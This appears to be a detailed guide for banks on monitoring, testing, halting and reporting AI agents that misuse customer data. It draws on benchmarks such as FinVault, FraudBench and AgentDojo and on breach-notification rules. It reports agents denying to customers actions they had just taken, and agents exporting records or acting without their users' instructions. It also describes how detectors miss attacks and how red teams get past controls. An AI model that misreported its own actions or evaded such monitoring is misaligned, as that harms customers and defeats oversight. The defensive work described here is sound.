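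Another option is to train a smaller model specifically for monitoring. *TrajAD* (2026) took correct sessions, introduced an error into each and let the session continue, then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to tell the altered sessions from the correct ones and find the faulty step. The system can then stop the agent before its next call. General-purpose models struggled with this task. But the errors were things like invalid parameters, endless loops and redundant steps, so the results are stronger evidence for catching an agent's own mistakes than for catching deliberate misuse.

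### Test scores that don't carry over

A bank that buys a detector will usually see a score from the seller's own test data. Abbasi and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on that score. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where the detectors scored between 0.473 and 0.520, about the same as guessing. The same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the attacks there weren't too hard to find.

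This is partly because detectors can learn accidental patterns in the training data. In AgentDrift's training set, the number "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, for reasons unrelated to the attacks. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in almost every attack and in no harmless session. A detector can score almost perfectly by spotting such clues, but they won't help it catch an attacker who writes a different email.

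AlignmentCheck scored 0.93 on AgentDojo with both models, without training on either set. This is evidence for language-model reviewers, but the score may be inflated because Meta had already evaluated the instructions on AgentDojo.

A detector that ranks sessions well can still fail if its alert threshold is wrong. One detector was trained on email, web, coding and medical sessions, then tested on banking sessions, which it had not seen before. Its ranking score was still 0.917, but at its original threshold it caught only 34.5% of the banking attacks. A bank can often fix this by setting the threshold on its own records, but it needs enough confirmed examples of harm to check how many the new threshold would catch, and few banks will have many.

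Other detectors need information that a bank normally can't get if it rents its model from a supplier. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes MindGuard, which has a reported average precision of 94% to 99%. It reads the model's attention weights, internal values that show how strongly each part of the text influenced the others. The same paper notes that another detector, trained on 35,000 artificial sessions, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

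### Reviewing alerts in stages

Since no single method is precise enough, a bank can use a method that needs little computing power to choose which calls to examine with one that needs more. In the example, rules and baselines check all 200,000 calls and produce 18 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. A language model then reads only the sessions behind those 1,018 alerts. At 27,500 tokens a session, that takes about 28 million tokens a day instead of 550 million.

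How much this helps the staff depends heavily on the language model in the second stage. If it performed as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on AgentDojo, it would forward 16 of the 18 true alerts and 38 false ones. Staff would then have 54 alerts to check, about 30% of them real. If it performed as that model did on AgentDrift, they would have about 329 alerts to check, and fewer than one in 20 would be real.

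The worse figure may well be closer to the truth, because the first stage has already flagged every harmless call that reaches the second, so the language model gets an unusually difficult set. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the simple combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. A bank has to measure the second stage on its own alerts before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

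Grouping related alerts also helps. If an agent makes 200 suspicious lookups in an hour, staff need one alert with a timeline. The screen should show the most dangerous cases first, so that a possible export to an outside address doesn't wait behind a £10 refund. Each alert should also have a deadline, as the Intesa Sanpaolo case shows, because a correct alert is of little use if the lookups continue for months.

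In a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase described a similar mixture of automated monitoring, alerts for exceptions, sampling and review after the event, with occasional spot checks for low-risk systems and more continuous oversight for high-risk ones. The bank says many of these practices are still at an early stage, and it gives no alert counts, false-alarm rates or share of misuse caught, so the response is weak evidence of what its systems can detect.

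Each stage also misses some harmful calls. Of the 20 in the example, the first stage fails to flag two and the second dismisses two more. The first two are harder to notice because no person or model ever looks at them. If the bank checked a random sample of 200 unflagged calls a day, it would come across one of them about once in 500 days.

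## Testing the monitoring and showing that it works

A bank rarely finds misuse in its live records that its controls missed, so it has to create harmful cases itself and check whether the controls catch them. It makes sense to start with tests that can't hurt anyone and end with tests that involve live systems.

### Five kinds of test

The bank starts with a copy of its systems filled with invented customers, so no real customer is affected if a test goes wrong and the agent emails 40,000 records to a stranger. The invented data should be as untidy as the real data, with joint accounts, duplicate names and customers who have moved, and there must be enough of it for the test. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) uses a simulated bank with 125 fictional customers, which is enough to test whether an agent resets the wrong person's PIN but too few to test a 40,000-row export. Tests on invented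 data can show whether the controls work as designed, but not how many false alerts real customers will cause.

Next, the bank adds harmful tasks, called seeded tasks, to the ordinary ones. For each seeded task, it writes down the harm, the control that should stop it, and the latest point at which stopping it would still help. The most informative tasks are close to a limit. In ten of the FraudBench tasks, only one detail of the request is wrong, such as a cash-machine limit $10 over the cap. For the invented bank's mortgage-letters agent, one task might export 500 customers' records in a day, which the gateway should allow, and another might export 501, which it should block. Each harmful task needs a nearly identical harmless one, because otherwise a control that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Seeded tasks can't reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

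The bank should judge the results from its audit log, not from what the agent wrote. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models through 156 cases in a simulated retail bank. In 26% of the runs that broke a rule, the agent denied to the customer that it had taken an action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan agreement after the 14-day limit and then wrote that it couldn't because the limit had passed. Anyone who read only those conversations would have recorded a correct refusal. The 26% is approximate, because language models identified the denials and the scripted customer's follow-up may have prompted some of them.

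A test that checks only the final result can also mislead. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking and five other regulated fields. In 80% of the runs that reached the right result, the agent had failed to meet a process requirement, such as the duty to tell a customer that she must confirm a dispute in writing. The customer-service agent should therefore fail a test if it refunds the correct amount, £10, without checking that there were two charges.

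The bank can then replay old log entries through its rules and detectors. At 200,000 calls a day, a month's log contains six million calls, nearly all harmless, so it gives a good estimate of the number of false alerts. But replay doesn't show how a live agent would respond to a block. The agent might give up or split the export into smaller pieces. Replay is also a poor way to count misses, because the bank doesn't know which of the old calls were harmful.

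After that, a separate team tries to get past the controls. It should have a goal, such as getting 1,000 customers' records out of the bank, and be free to choose its methods. It also needs several attempts. *FinVault* tested eight attack techniques on each of 107 weaknesses in simulated financial firms. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, only 6.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one technique worked on 26% of the weaknesses. Attacks should also continue after the agent's first refusal. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which describes the finance benchmark CNFinBench, found that violations under one type of attack rose by 280% in the second round of conversation. A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but the team may fail because it lacks time or skill, so the bank can't calculate a miss rate from the results.

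Finally, the bank practises using its kill switch, ideally at night and without warning the staff on duty. A drill shows how long a halt takes and whether any calls still get through afterwards. It can't test whether one ambiguous alert would make staff willing to halt an agent that was handling thousands of real complaints. The Financial Stability Board suggested in its draft that firms include AI scenarios in their cyber tests and exercises, so a bank can add the drill to an exercise it already runs.

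### What to measure

Suppose a tester makes the bank's fraud agent look up customers unrelated to its cases, one every 18 seconds. The bank's rule allows 20 such lookups in 24 hours, so the alert goes out at the 21st, six minutes after the first. A reviewer opens the alert 24 minutes later and needs another five minutes to halt the agent. The table uses this drill for the second and third measures and invented figures for the rest.

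| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded harms caught | Harmful tests that the controls blocked, or flagged by a set deadline, divided by all harmful tests | 57 of 60, or 95% |
| Records exposed before detection | Different customers whose records the agent wrongly opened or sent before the first alert | 21 |
| Time to containment | Time from the first harmful call until no more can succeed | 35 minutes |
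| False alerts per reviewer | False alerts in a day, divided by the reviewers on duty | 38 ÷ 2 = 19 |
| Share of approvals refused | Requests that reviewers refused, divided by all the requests they decided | 6 of 640, or 0.9% |

By the time the reviewer halts the agent, it has opened 117 records, 96 of them after the alert. A more sensitive detector would therefore do little to reduce the damage. The bank would gain more by having software suspend the agent when the alert goes out.

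A bank should report its worst drill result next to the median, because the median can hide a rare but serious failure. If nine drills expose ten records each and the tenth exposes 40,000, the median is still ten. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

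The share of requests that reviewers refuse means little on its own. A refusal rate of 0.9% could mean that the agent is reliable or that the reviewers are not reading the requests. A better test is to mix invented harmful requests into the queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse only 12 of 20, they would probably miss many real ones too.

### What 60 tests can prove

Even if the monitoring catches all 60 seeded harms, its true miss rate may not be zero. Monitoring that misses 5% of harms would still catch 60 in a row about one time in 22. To find the highest miss rate that is consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence, the bank sets the chance of that result to 5%:

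(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Here p is the true miss rate, which could be as high as about 5%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives almost the same answer. To lower the upper limit on p to 1%, the bank needs 299 tests without a miss, and for 0.1% it needs nearly 3,000. A single miss in 60 tests raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If 60 harmless tests set off no alerts, the false-alarm rate could still be 5%, which would mean about 10,000 false alerts on 200,000 calls a day. Replaying millions of real calls is therefore a better way to measure the rate.

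The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose the 60 tests are 12 scenarios that the bank ran five times each. A rule that counts the rows in each call but not the total will miss the export made of many small calls in all five runs. If every scenario gives the same result on all its runs, the bank has only 12 independent tests, and the true miss rate could be as high as 22%.

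The *FinVault* results show this effect. If each attempt on Claude Haiku 4.5 independently had a 6.7% chance of success, at least one of the eight techniques would have worked on about 43% of the weaknesses (1 − 0.933⁸). The actual figure was 26%, because the successes were concentrated in the same weaknesses. The benchmark's 856 attacks therefore provide less information than 856 independent attacks would.

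Repeated runs are still useful for measuring reliability. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a banking benchmark whose main measure, pass^k, counts a task only if the agent completes it in all k trials. A bank can likewise count a scenario as caught only if the monitoring catches it every time, and use the number of scenarios as its sample size. But the result covers only the kinds of harm in the test set, and an attacker will look for one that the bank left out.

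### When to test again

A test result applies to the version of the system that the bank tested, including the software around the model. Huyut kept each model fixed and changed only that software, which controls what the model sees, how it calls tools and whether anything checks its actions. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its instructions. Another model's results varied by just 1.9 percentage points. The difference in effect between models was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07), and all four models were open and of moderate size. Still, the 11.5-point difference in the first model's results is a good reason to retest when the surrounding software changes, even if the model doesn't.

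After a new model version, the bank should repeat all its seeded tasks and rebuild its detectors' baselines. When the agent gets a new tool, the bank should add tasks that combine it with each tool the agent already has. After a change to the agent's instructions, the harmless twins matter as much as the harmful tasks, because stricter wording can stop the agent from doing legitimate work. If a supplier moves its servers or replaces a subcontractor, the bank should check where the data goes, whether the log is still complete, and whether the kill switch still works.

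Suppliers don't always announce changes, so a bank can also run a small, fixed set of tests every night and investigate if the results suddenly shift.

### How closely published benchmarks resemble a bank

Researchers published several benchmarks for financial agents in 2025 and 2026. Most measure how often an agent misbehaves, not whether a bank would notice, so they are more useful as a source of test ideas than as evidence about monitoring. The table lists the four closest to a bank's work.

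| Benchmark | What resembles a bank | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| *FinVault* | Loans, insurance claims and payments, with databases the agent can change, permission checks and logs | Little ordinary customer service; only 12% of the weaknesses involve leaked information |
| Pai and Xian's FraudBench | Fraudulent callers, 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents | No honest customers in the reported tests; a language model graded the transcripts |
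| CXBench | Required steps based on actual regulations | Only 20 of the 120 tasks are in banking; the tests cover procedure, not theft |
| Huyut's simulated bank | Fee refunds with a €50 limit, identity checks and payment screening | No attackers, and only two invented customers |

FraudBench comes closest to testing the danger the invented bank faces. The four agents Pai and Xian tested on it did badly, handling between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 attacks safely. The best agent, Gemini 3.6 Flash, fell from 64.5% to 51.0% when it had to find the relevant policy documents itself, as a bank's agent normally would.

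On the nine tasks about stealing data, the two best agents each handled eight safely. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as 43%. The researchers ran each task only once and describe the results as preliminary.

Some results overlap more than they appear to. The main tests in *FinHarness* ran the same 107 attacks and 107 harmless cases as FinVault, once each, so they don't independently confirm that those cases resemble real work. FraudBench reuses the simulated bank from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents serve legitimate customers. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) is less relevant because it tests whether models refuse harmful financial requests, not what agents do with tools.

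None of the four in the table is a good test for a slow bulk export. A bank has to build that test itself, with thousands of customers and days of ordinary work among which the export could go unnoticed.

### Evidence for an examiner or auditor

The OCC (2026) lists testing, documentation and internal audit under the assurance pillar of its framework. It doesn't require a particular file, but a bank that keeps the records below can answer most of the likely questions.

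| Evidence | For the invented bank | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The customer-service agent may refund a card fee within 90 days of the charge | Request a refund of last year's fee in the test system |
| Gateway rules | The letters agent's limit of 500 customers a day, the reason for it and the last person to change it | Compare the written limit with the one in the software |
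| Test results | Every seeded task, the agent's version, the expected and actual results, and the repairs after each miss | Rerun a few tasks, including some that the controls once missed |
| Audit log | One refund, from the customer's message to the payment | Choose the refund at random |
| Alerts and approvals | Who handled each one, when, and what they decided | Look for late answers and very fast approvals |
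| Changes | The date of each model, tool, prompt or supplier change, next to the date of the retest | Ask the supplier for its own list of changes |
| Kill-switch drills | Minutes to halt the fraud agent, and any calls that succeeded afterwards | Compare the report with the database's own log |

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should review these records. Greenberg Traurig notes that highly autonomous or rapidly changing uses may need more frequent audits.

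Monitoring that exists only on paper usually leaves signs. The test reports may never record a miss, or the latest one may be older than the current model. The policy might set a limit of 500 customers while the gateway applies 5,000. The inventory might list 12 agents when the bank has issued credentials to 19. Alerts may stay open for months, as happened at Intesa Sanpaolo. One reviewer may approve hundreds of refunds a day, spending 20 seconds on each and refusing none.

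An examiner can also pick a seeded task and ask the bank to run it that afternoon. If the bank needs three weeks to prepare, it probably doesn't test very often.

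## Stopping an agent and reporting a data breach

Once a bank confirms that an agent is misusing customer data, it has to stop the agent and tell the authorities and customers who are entitled to know. A hasty shutdown can destroy evidence the bank needs for those reports.

Suppose the invented bank's mortgage agent has started emailing customers' records to an outside address. A sensible response has seven steps:

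1. Hold the agent's pending calls at the gateway. Deleting them would destroy evidence of what it was about to do, and some may be genuine work.
2. Revoke its tokens and keys, and refuse it new ones. This also shuts out anyone who has copied them.
3. Stop its sub-agents and any jobs it has scheduled.
4. Preserve the logs, and suspend any automatic deletion.
5. Count the customers whose records left the bank.
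6. Recover the data if possible, and otherwise limit what a thief can do with it.
7. Move the agent's work to staff or to simpler software.

The first three steps stop further losses, so they can't wait. Different people can then work on the remaining steps at the same time. Customers with urgent problems shouldn't have to wait until the bank finishes its count.

### What keeps running after the model stops

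Turning off the model prevents new tool calls but doesn't cancel calls that other software has already accepted. Suppose the mortgage agent has divided 12,000 customers' records among 240 emails, with 50 customers in each, and the bank's mail server sends one email a minute. If staff turn off the model after ten minutes, the server will still send the other 230 emails over the next nearly four hours, exposing another 11,500 customers' records. Staff also have to stop the mail queue, because holding calls at the gateway doesn't stop emails that have already passed through it.

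Scheduled jobs are easy to miss when stopping an agent. If the agent set up a report to run every Monday, the bank's scheduling software may run it under a different account long after the agent has stopped. Sub-agents have their own tokens and can keep running after the agent that started them stops. Some tools check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. Software that keeps the bank's services available may also restart the agent automatically.

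A kill switch should therefore also find these leftover processes, one of the things banks were reviewing in the Reuters report. The bank can search the audit log for the agent's task numbers. It should also check the scheduler and the mail server directly, because their records may include jobs that did not go through the gateway. The search is much easier if the agent can create jobs only through the gateway, which can then list and cancel them.

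The OCC's framework mentions mechanisms for suspending and terminating an agent, according to the National Law Review. Suspension is usually the better first choice, because terminating the agent may erase the working memory that investigators need.

### When to restrict an agent instead of stopping it

Stopping the agent completely is safest when the bank doesn't know what caused the problem. If an attacker has stolen the agent's key or planted instructions in its messages, the attacker may switch to another tool when the bank blocks one.

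Partly restricting an agent is better than stopping it when the bank knows which action is dangerous, can block that action outside the model, and would harm customers by stopping everything. For example, if the bank's fraud agent sends a case file to the wrong bank, staff can block all outgoing files while the agent continues to investigate payments. Stopping the agent would leave 200 suspicious payments a day unexamined or waiting for staff.

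The fallback also has to be large enough to take over the agent's work. The invented bank's customer-service agent issues 4,000 refunds a day, and one person can handle about 160, so stopping the agent completely would require 25 people for refunds alone. If ordinary software could pay the 2,400 refunds where the bank's records show a duplicate charge, ten people could handle the rest. A second agent with the same model and tools would be a poor fallback, because the message that manipulated the first could also manipulate the second.

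Greenberg Traurig advises banks to plan for agents that operate incorrectly, not only for outages. A plan for an outage assumes that the agent's earlier work was correct. If the agent made errors or was misused, the bank also has to check that work and repair it, such as by refunding customers it wrongly charged. Staff also need a list of unfinished tasks, or they may repeat a refund that the agent issued just before it stopped.

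### Counting the customers and containing the data

The *Interagency Guidance on Response Programs for Unauthorized Access to Customer Information* advises banks to contain an incident while preserving records and other evidence. The Federal Reserve and other banking agencies issued the guidance in 2005 to interpret the binding Interagency Guidelines on information security.

As with Regulation S-P, precise logs let the bank notify fewer customers. Without them, it should notify everyone in the affected group of files if misuse is reasonably possible. The bank should therefore count the different customers involved in all the agent's recent calls, including calls that didn't set off an alert.

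A bank often can't get leaked data back. It can't reliably recall an email from another company's server, so it has to ask the recipient to delete the message and confirm this in writing. The bank has almost no reason to trust that confirmation unless it comes from someone it knows, such as a broker it works with. If the agent instead sent a link to a file on the bank's own server, the bank can disable the link and check whether anyone opened it. In either case, the bank can watch the affected accounts for fraud, or freeze or close them.

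### Who must be told, and when

The table covers the main notification rules. Their deadlines range from hours to a month, but what triggers the duty to notify and when the deadline starts to run matter just as much.

| Rule | Firms covered | Trigger | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies' 36-hour rule | Banks, savings associations, their holding companies and foreign banks' US operations | An incident that has materially disrupted the bank's business or is reasonably likely to | To the regulator as soon as possible, within 36 hours | When the bank determines that such an incident has occurred |
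| Interagency response guidance | Banks | Unauthorized access to or use of sensitive customer information | To the regulator as soon as possible | When the bank becomes aware |
| Interagency response guidance | Banks | Misuse of a customer's sensitive information has occurred or is reasonably possible | To the customer as soon as possible | When a prompt investigation reaches that conclusion |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Non-bank financial firms under the FTC | Someone acquires unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers without their authorization | To the FTC as soon as possible, within 30 days | On the first day any employee or other representative knows, except the wrongdoer |
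| Regulation S-P | Brokers, dealers, investment companies, registered advisers and transfer agents | Actual or reasonably likely unauthorized access to or use of sensitive customer information, unless an investigation finds substantial harm unlikely | To the customer as soon as practicable, within 30 days | When the firm becomes aware that unauthorized access or use is at least reasonably likely |
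| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.17 | Firms with a New York financial licence or charter | A cybersecurity event that the firm must report to another authority, that is reasonably likely to harm a material part of its operations, or that puts ransomware in a material part of its systems | To the state's financial regulator within 72 hours | When the firm determines that such an incident has occurred |
| GDPR Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | To the data-protection authority within 72 hours, where feasible | When the organisation becomes aware |
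| GDPR Article 34 | The same organisations | A breach likely to put people at high risk | To the people affected without undue delay | No separate fixed clock |
| DORA | Most regulated EU financial firms | A major technology incident | To the supervisor within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; further reports follow | At classification and at awareness |

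US states also have their own breach laws, and listed companies may have to inform investors. The UK GDPR has the same 72-hour deadline as the EU GDPR.

Binding EU technical standards define which incidents are "major" under DORA, and a data leak can qualify even if every system keeps running. The incident must affect critical services, which include financial services that require authorisation. It must also either involve successful malicious access that could lead to data losses, or cross at least two of several thresholds. These include costs above €100,000, effects in two or more member states, and data losses that affect the firm's ability to meet regulatory requirements.

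### Why a leak may fall outside the 36-hour rule

The OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification*, the version of the 36-hour rule for national banks, requires a bank to report an event that meets two conditions. First, the event must cause actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, as a leak of customer records does. Second, it must materially disrupt or degrade the bank's business, or be reasonably likely to. The disruption or degradation could affect service to a material portion of the bank's customers, a business line whose failure would cause a material loss, or operations that matter for US financial stability.

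*Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021) gives seven examples of reportable incidents in the explanation that accompanied the rule. They include long outages, a failed system upgrade and ransomware on a core system, but no theft of data that leaves the bank running normally. An agent can email 12,000 records to a stranger without causing any of the listed incidents.

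A bank's response to a leak could itself create a reportable incident. One of the agencies' examples is malware that forces a bank to disconnect systems that support its main business from the internet. By the same reasoning, a bank that shuts down customer service for a day to contain a leak may have a reportable incident, even if the leak alone was not reportable. This is another reason to consider a partial restriction.

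Banks and trade groups asked for 72 hours to match New York and the GDPR, but the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC kept the deadline at 36 because the notice is simple. A phone call or email is enough, and no form is required. The agencies also expected banks to take a reasonable time to determine what had happened before the 36 hours began. A bank that is unsure can call its regulator, and the agencies generally don't expect to penalise a bank for a mistaken report.

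A bank may still have to report a leak outside the 36-hour rule to the same regulator under the 2005 guidance, depending on whether the data was "sensitive customer information". Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a name, address or phone number counts when it appears with something like a Social Security number, an account number or a password. The 40,000-row mortgage report in the earlier log entry contained names, addresses, emails and balances, so it might not qualify, but it would if it also contained account numbers.

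### Whether access by the bank's own agent is unauthorized

Several of these rules depend on whether access or use was "unauthorized." Once the data reaches an outsider who had no authority to read it, a bank has a weak argument that the access was authorized because its agent had permission to open the records.

A firm has even less room to argue that its agent's access was authorized under the FTC's rule, because that rule depends on the customer's authorization, not the firm's. The 36-hour rule doesn't require unauthorized access, and the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC confirm that it covers incidents "from whatever cause". Under the GDPR, a breach includes accidental disclosure, so an agent can cause one by confusing two people with the same name in an address book and sending personal data to the wrong one.

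A breach is harder to identify when an agent uses valid credentials to open 200 records its task doesn't require but sends nothing outside the bank. The bank could reasonably treat this as unauthorized use under the US rules, although the texts don't mention AI agents. The GDPR position is clearer, because the Italian authority treated the Intesa Sanpaolo employee's lookups as a breach even though the employee had access rights.

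New York's definition may not cover accidents. It covers any act or attempt to gain unauthorized access to, disrupt or misuse a system or its information. A prompt injection fits easily, but an agent's accidental error is harder to classify. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question, so a bank should be wary of using this doubt as a reason not to report.

### Changes proposed in 2026

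The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on a package called the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that firms would have 96 hours to notify the authority, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk.

*The Brussels Times* says in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that each member state would have one entry point for reporting cyber and data incidents under different EU laws. This could save a bank from filing similar reports in several places.

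None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the law changes, firms have to follow the existing 72-hour rule. In the United States, the OCC's 36-hour rule was still in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) in June 2026.

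### A leak discovered at 09:00 on a Monday

Suppose the invented bank is a US national bank with a branch in Frankfurt. Overnight, its mortgage agent sent 240 emails to an outside address, and nobody stopped the mail queue. The emails contained the names, addresses and account numbers of 12,000 customers, 9,000 from the US business and 3,000 from the Frankfurt branch. Whether DORA applies to a non-EU bank's branch can depend on the host country's law, so the example assumes that it does.

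| Time | What happens | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 23:00 | The mail server starts sending the emails | None, because nobody at the bank knows |
| Monday, 09:00 | An analyst confirms that customer records went outside | The GDPR report is due by Thursday at 09:00; if the incident is major, the first DORA notice is due by Tuesday at 09:00 at the latest |
| Monday, 09:05 | Staff hold the agent's calls, revoke its credentials and stop its jobs | None, as long as the bank's services keep running |
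| Monday, 09:30 | The log confirms that the emails contained account numbers | The bank should tell the OCC as soon as possible under the 2005 guidance |
| Monday, 11:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major because of the data loss and costs above €100,000 | The first DORA notice is now due by 15:00 |
| Monday, 15:00 | The bank sends that notice | An intermediate report is due by Thursday at 15:00, and a final report within a month of that one |

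The bank also has to notify customers, but with no fixed deadline in hours. Misuse is reasonably possible when a stranger has customers' account numbers, so the bank should write to the 9,000 US customers as soon as possible. It must also write to the 3,000 branch customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high, which is likely here.

The 36-hour notice period hasn't started, because the bank is still serving its customers. If staff had instead shut down the whole mail system and determined at 14:00 on Monday that this had materially disrupted the bank's business, the bank would have to notify the OCC by 02:00 on Wednesday.

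Three other deadlines don't apply because they cover other types of firm. A mortgage lender regulated by the FTC would have 30 days to report the same leak to the agency, and a broker would have up to 30 days to notify its customers under Regulation S-P. If the leak was a cybersecurity event, a bank with a New York charter would have 72 hours from its determination to report it. The bank's duty to report to the German data-protection authority would meet the rest of New York's test, even without any disruption.

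The GDPR deadline for reporting a breach runs from when the bank becomes aware of it, and an unanswered alert could make that time harder to defend. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, considers an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If an alert went out at 23:10 on Sunday and nobody opened it that night, the bank could argue that it became aware only on Monday. The authority might reply that the bank should have had someone reading alerts overnight, when the 12,000 records were leaving its systems.

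To meet these deadlines, the bank needs several facts quickly, and most of them come from its logs.

| Fact | Where the bank finds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers were affected | The list of customer codes saved with each export | Who gets a notice, and whether the FTC's threshold of 500 would apply |
| Which of them belong to the Frankfurt branch | The same codes, matched with the branch's records | How many people to report under the GDPR, and how far DORA applies |
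| Which fields the emails contained | The tool call's parameters | Whether the data was sensitive, and how high the risk is |
| Where the emails went and whether they arrived | The destination field and the mail server's record | Whether the bank can recover or contain the data |
| What caused the calls | The task and the message that triggered it | Whether this was an attack or a mistake |
| When staff first knew | The alert's timestamp and the name of the person who opened it | When the GDPR and DORA clocks started |
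| Whether services kept running | Records of system availability, not the agent's log | Whether the 36-hour clock started |

If the bank hasn't finished counting the affected customers by Thursday morning, it should report the breach to the data-protection authority anyway. Article 33 of the GDPR allows approximate numbers and lets a firm add information in stages, so the bank can write "about 3,000 branch customers" in its first report.

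## Monitoring agents the firm does not run

Customers and suppliers also run agents that use a bank's systems. The bank's logs cover these agents much less fully than its own agents, because the bank can't read their instructions or reasoning. It sees only what reaches its systems, mainly logins, sessions and requests for data. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC's November framework describes outside agents that enter through a bank's ordinary channels as a source of "channel risk".

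### What the bank can see

Suppose a customer gives a personal AI agent her banking password and asks it why her balance is low. The agent signs in to the bank's website and reads six months of transactions. The bank records her username, the time, the device, the network address and the pages the agent opened. If the agent then pays £500 to a stranger, the bank can't tell whether she asked for the payment, the agent misunderstood her, or the agent followed an instruction planted in a web page.

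The bank can look for signs that software is using the account. KPMG suggests watching for round-the-clock activity with bursts of tiny transactions that are unusual for the customer, and for many small transfers just under a limit. These signs are weak evidence. A budgeting app may also sign in at 3 a.m., and an agent working in the customer's own browser can leave the same device and IP address in the log as the customer does. Even if the bank correctly guesses that software made a payment, it doesn't know whether the customer wanted it.

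The bank gets much better evidence if the customer authorises the agent on a page the bank controls. The bank can then issue the agent its own token, so the log separates the agent's requests from the customer's.

### The reports of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that large US banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their logins and permission to use them, which breaks most banks' terms. Unnamed sources also said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised one.

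Reuters followed the same day with *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, in which Nair, Basil and colleagues cited two people who confirmed that major banks were blocking outside agents. They attributed the claim about independent actions to Axios, so that claim depends on one outlet's unnamed sources. Mills gave a calmer account in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, saying that the agents were largely following their users' instructions and weren't draining accounts. One example of an unapproved action was an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first asking the account holder. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money from this activity.

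The banks' own statements are narrower. A Chase spokesperson said that customers should not give their passwords to anyone. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. Both can be true, because a bank can block agents as a precaution. Morgan Stanley's statement also may not cover agents that got in with valid passwords, since the bank might not call those rogue. CBS News and an unnamed source in the Reuters report said more broadly that Morgan Stanley had seen no unauthorized agents at all, but a bank can't be sure of that unless it can recognise every agent.

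The broker Charles Schwab is the only firm in these reports to give a number. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. He took this as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their accounts. The figure includes only agents that Schwab recognised, so it is a poor measure of how many clients use agents.

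### Blocking, read-only access and restricted connections

The firms' responses differ mainly in what they still let an agent do.

| Response | Examples | What the agent can do | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block agents that use customers' passwords | Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Schwab | Nothing, if the firm recognises it | The attempts it recognises |
| Read-only access through open banking | Citi, JPMorgan Chase | Read account data through an approved provider | The provider's requests, but often not what the agent does with the data |
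| Restricted direct connection | Schwab's pilot | Read account data and, for some clients, place trades | Each request the agent makes through the connection |

Open banking lets a customer share account data with another company, usually through a provider that links banks and apps. Mother Jones reports that Meta's personal agent, Muse, gets bank data through services such as Plaid. Some users give Plaid their bank password, while others approve the connection through the bank's portal. Using the portal is much safer, because nobody else learns the password and the bank can cancel that one connection.

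An agent with read-only access cannot make a mistaken payment, but it can still leak what it reads. The agent's provider also gives thieves a new place to steal records in bulk, because it may hold data on thousands of customers.

Schwab's connection uses MCP, the protocol for linking agents to tools. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that Schwab controls the authentication and bars the model from moving clients' funds. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* says that clients with accounts on its thinkorswim trading platform can also prepare, place and manage trades through their AI, with the client "in-the-loop". Some coverage omits this and describes the planned connection as read-only. The pilot is open to selected clients who use Anthropic's Claude. An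 agent that can't move funds can still lose money by buying the wrong shares, so much depends on how carefully the client checks each trade.

IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that these limits come from the permissions Schwab sets, not from MCP, so another firm could use the same protocol to let agents move money.

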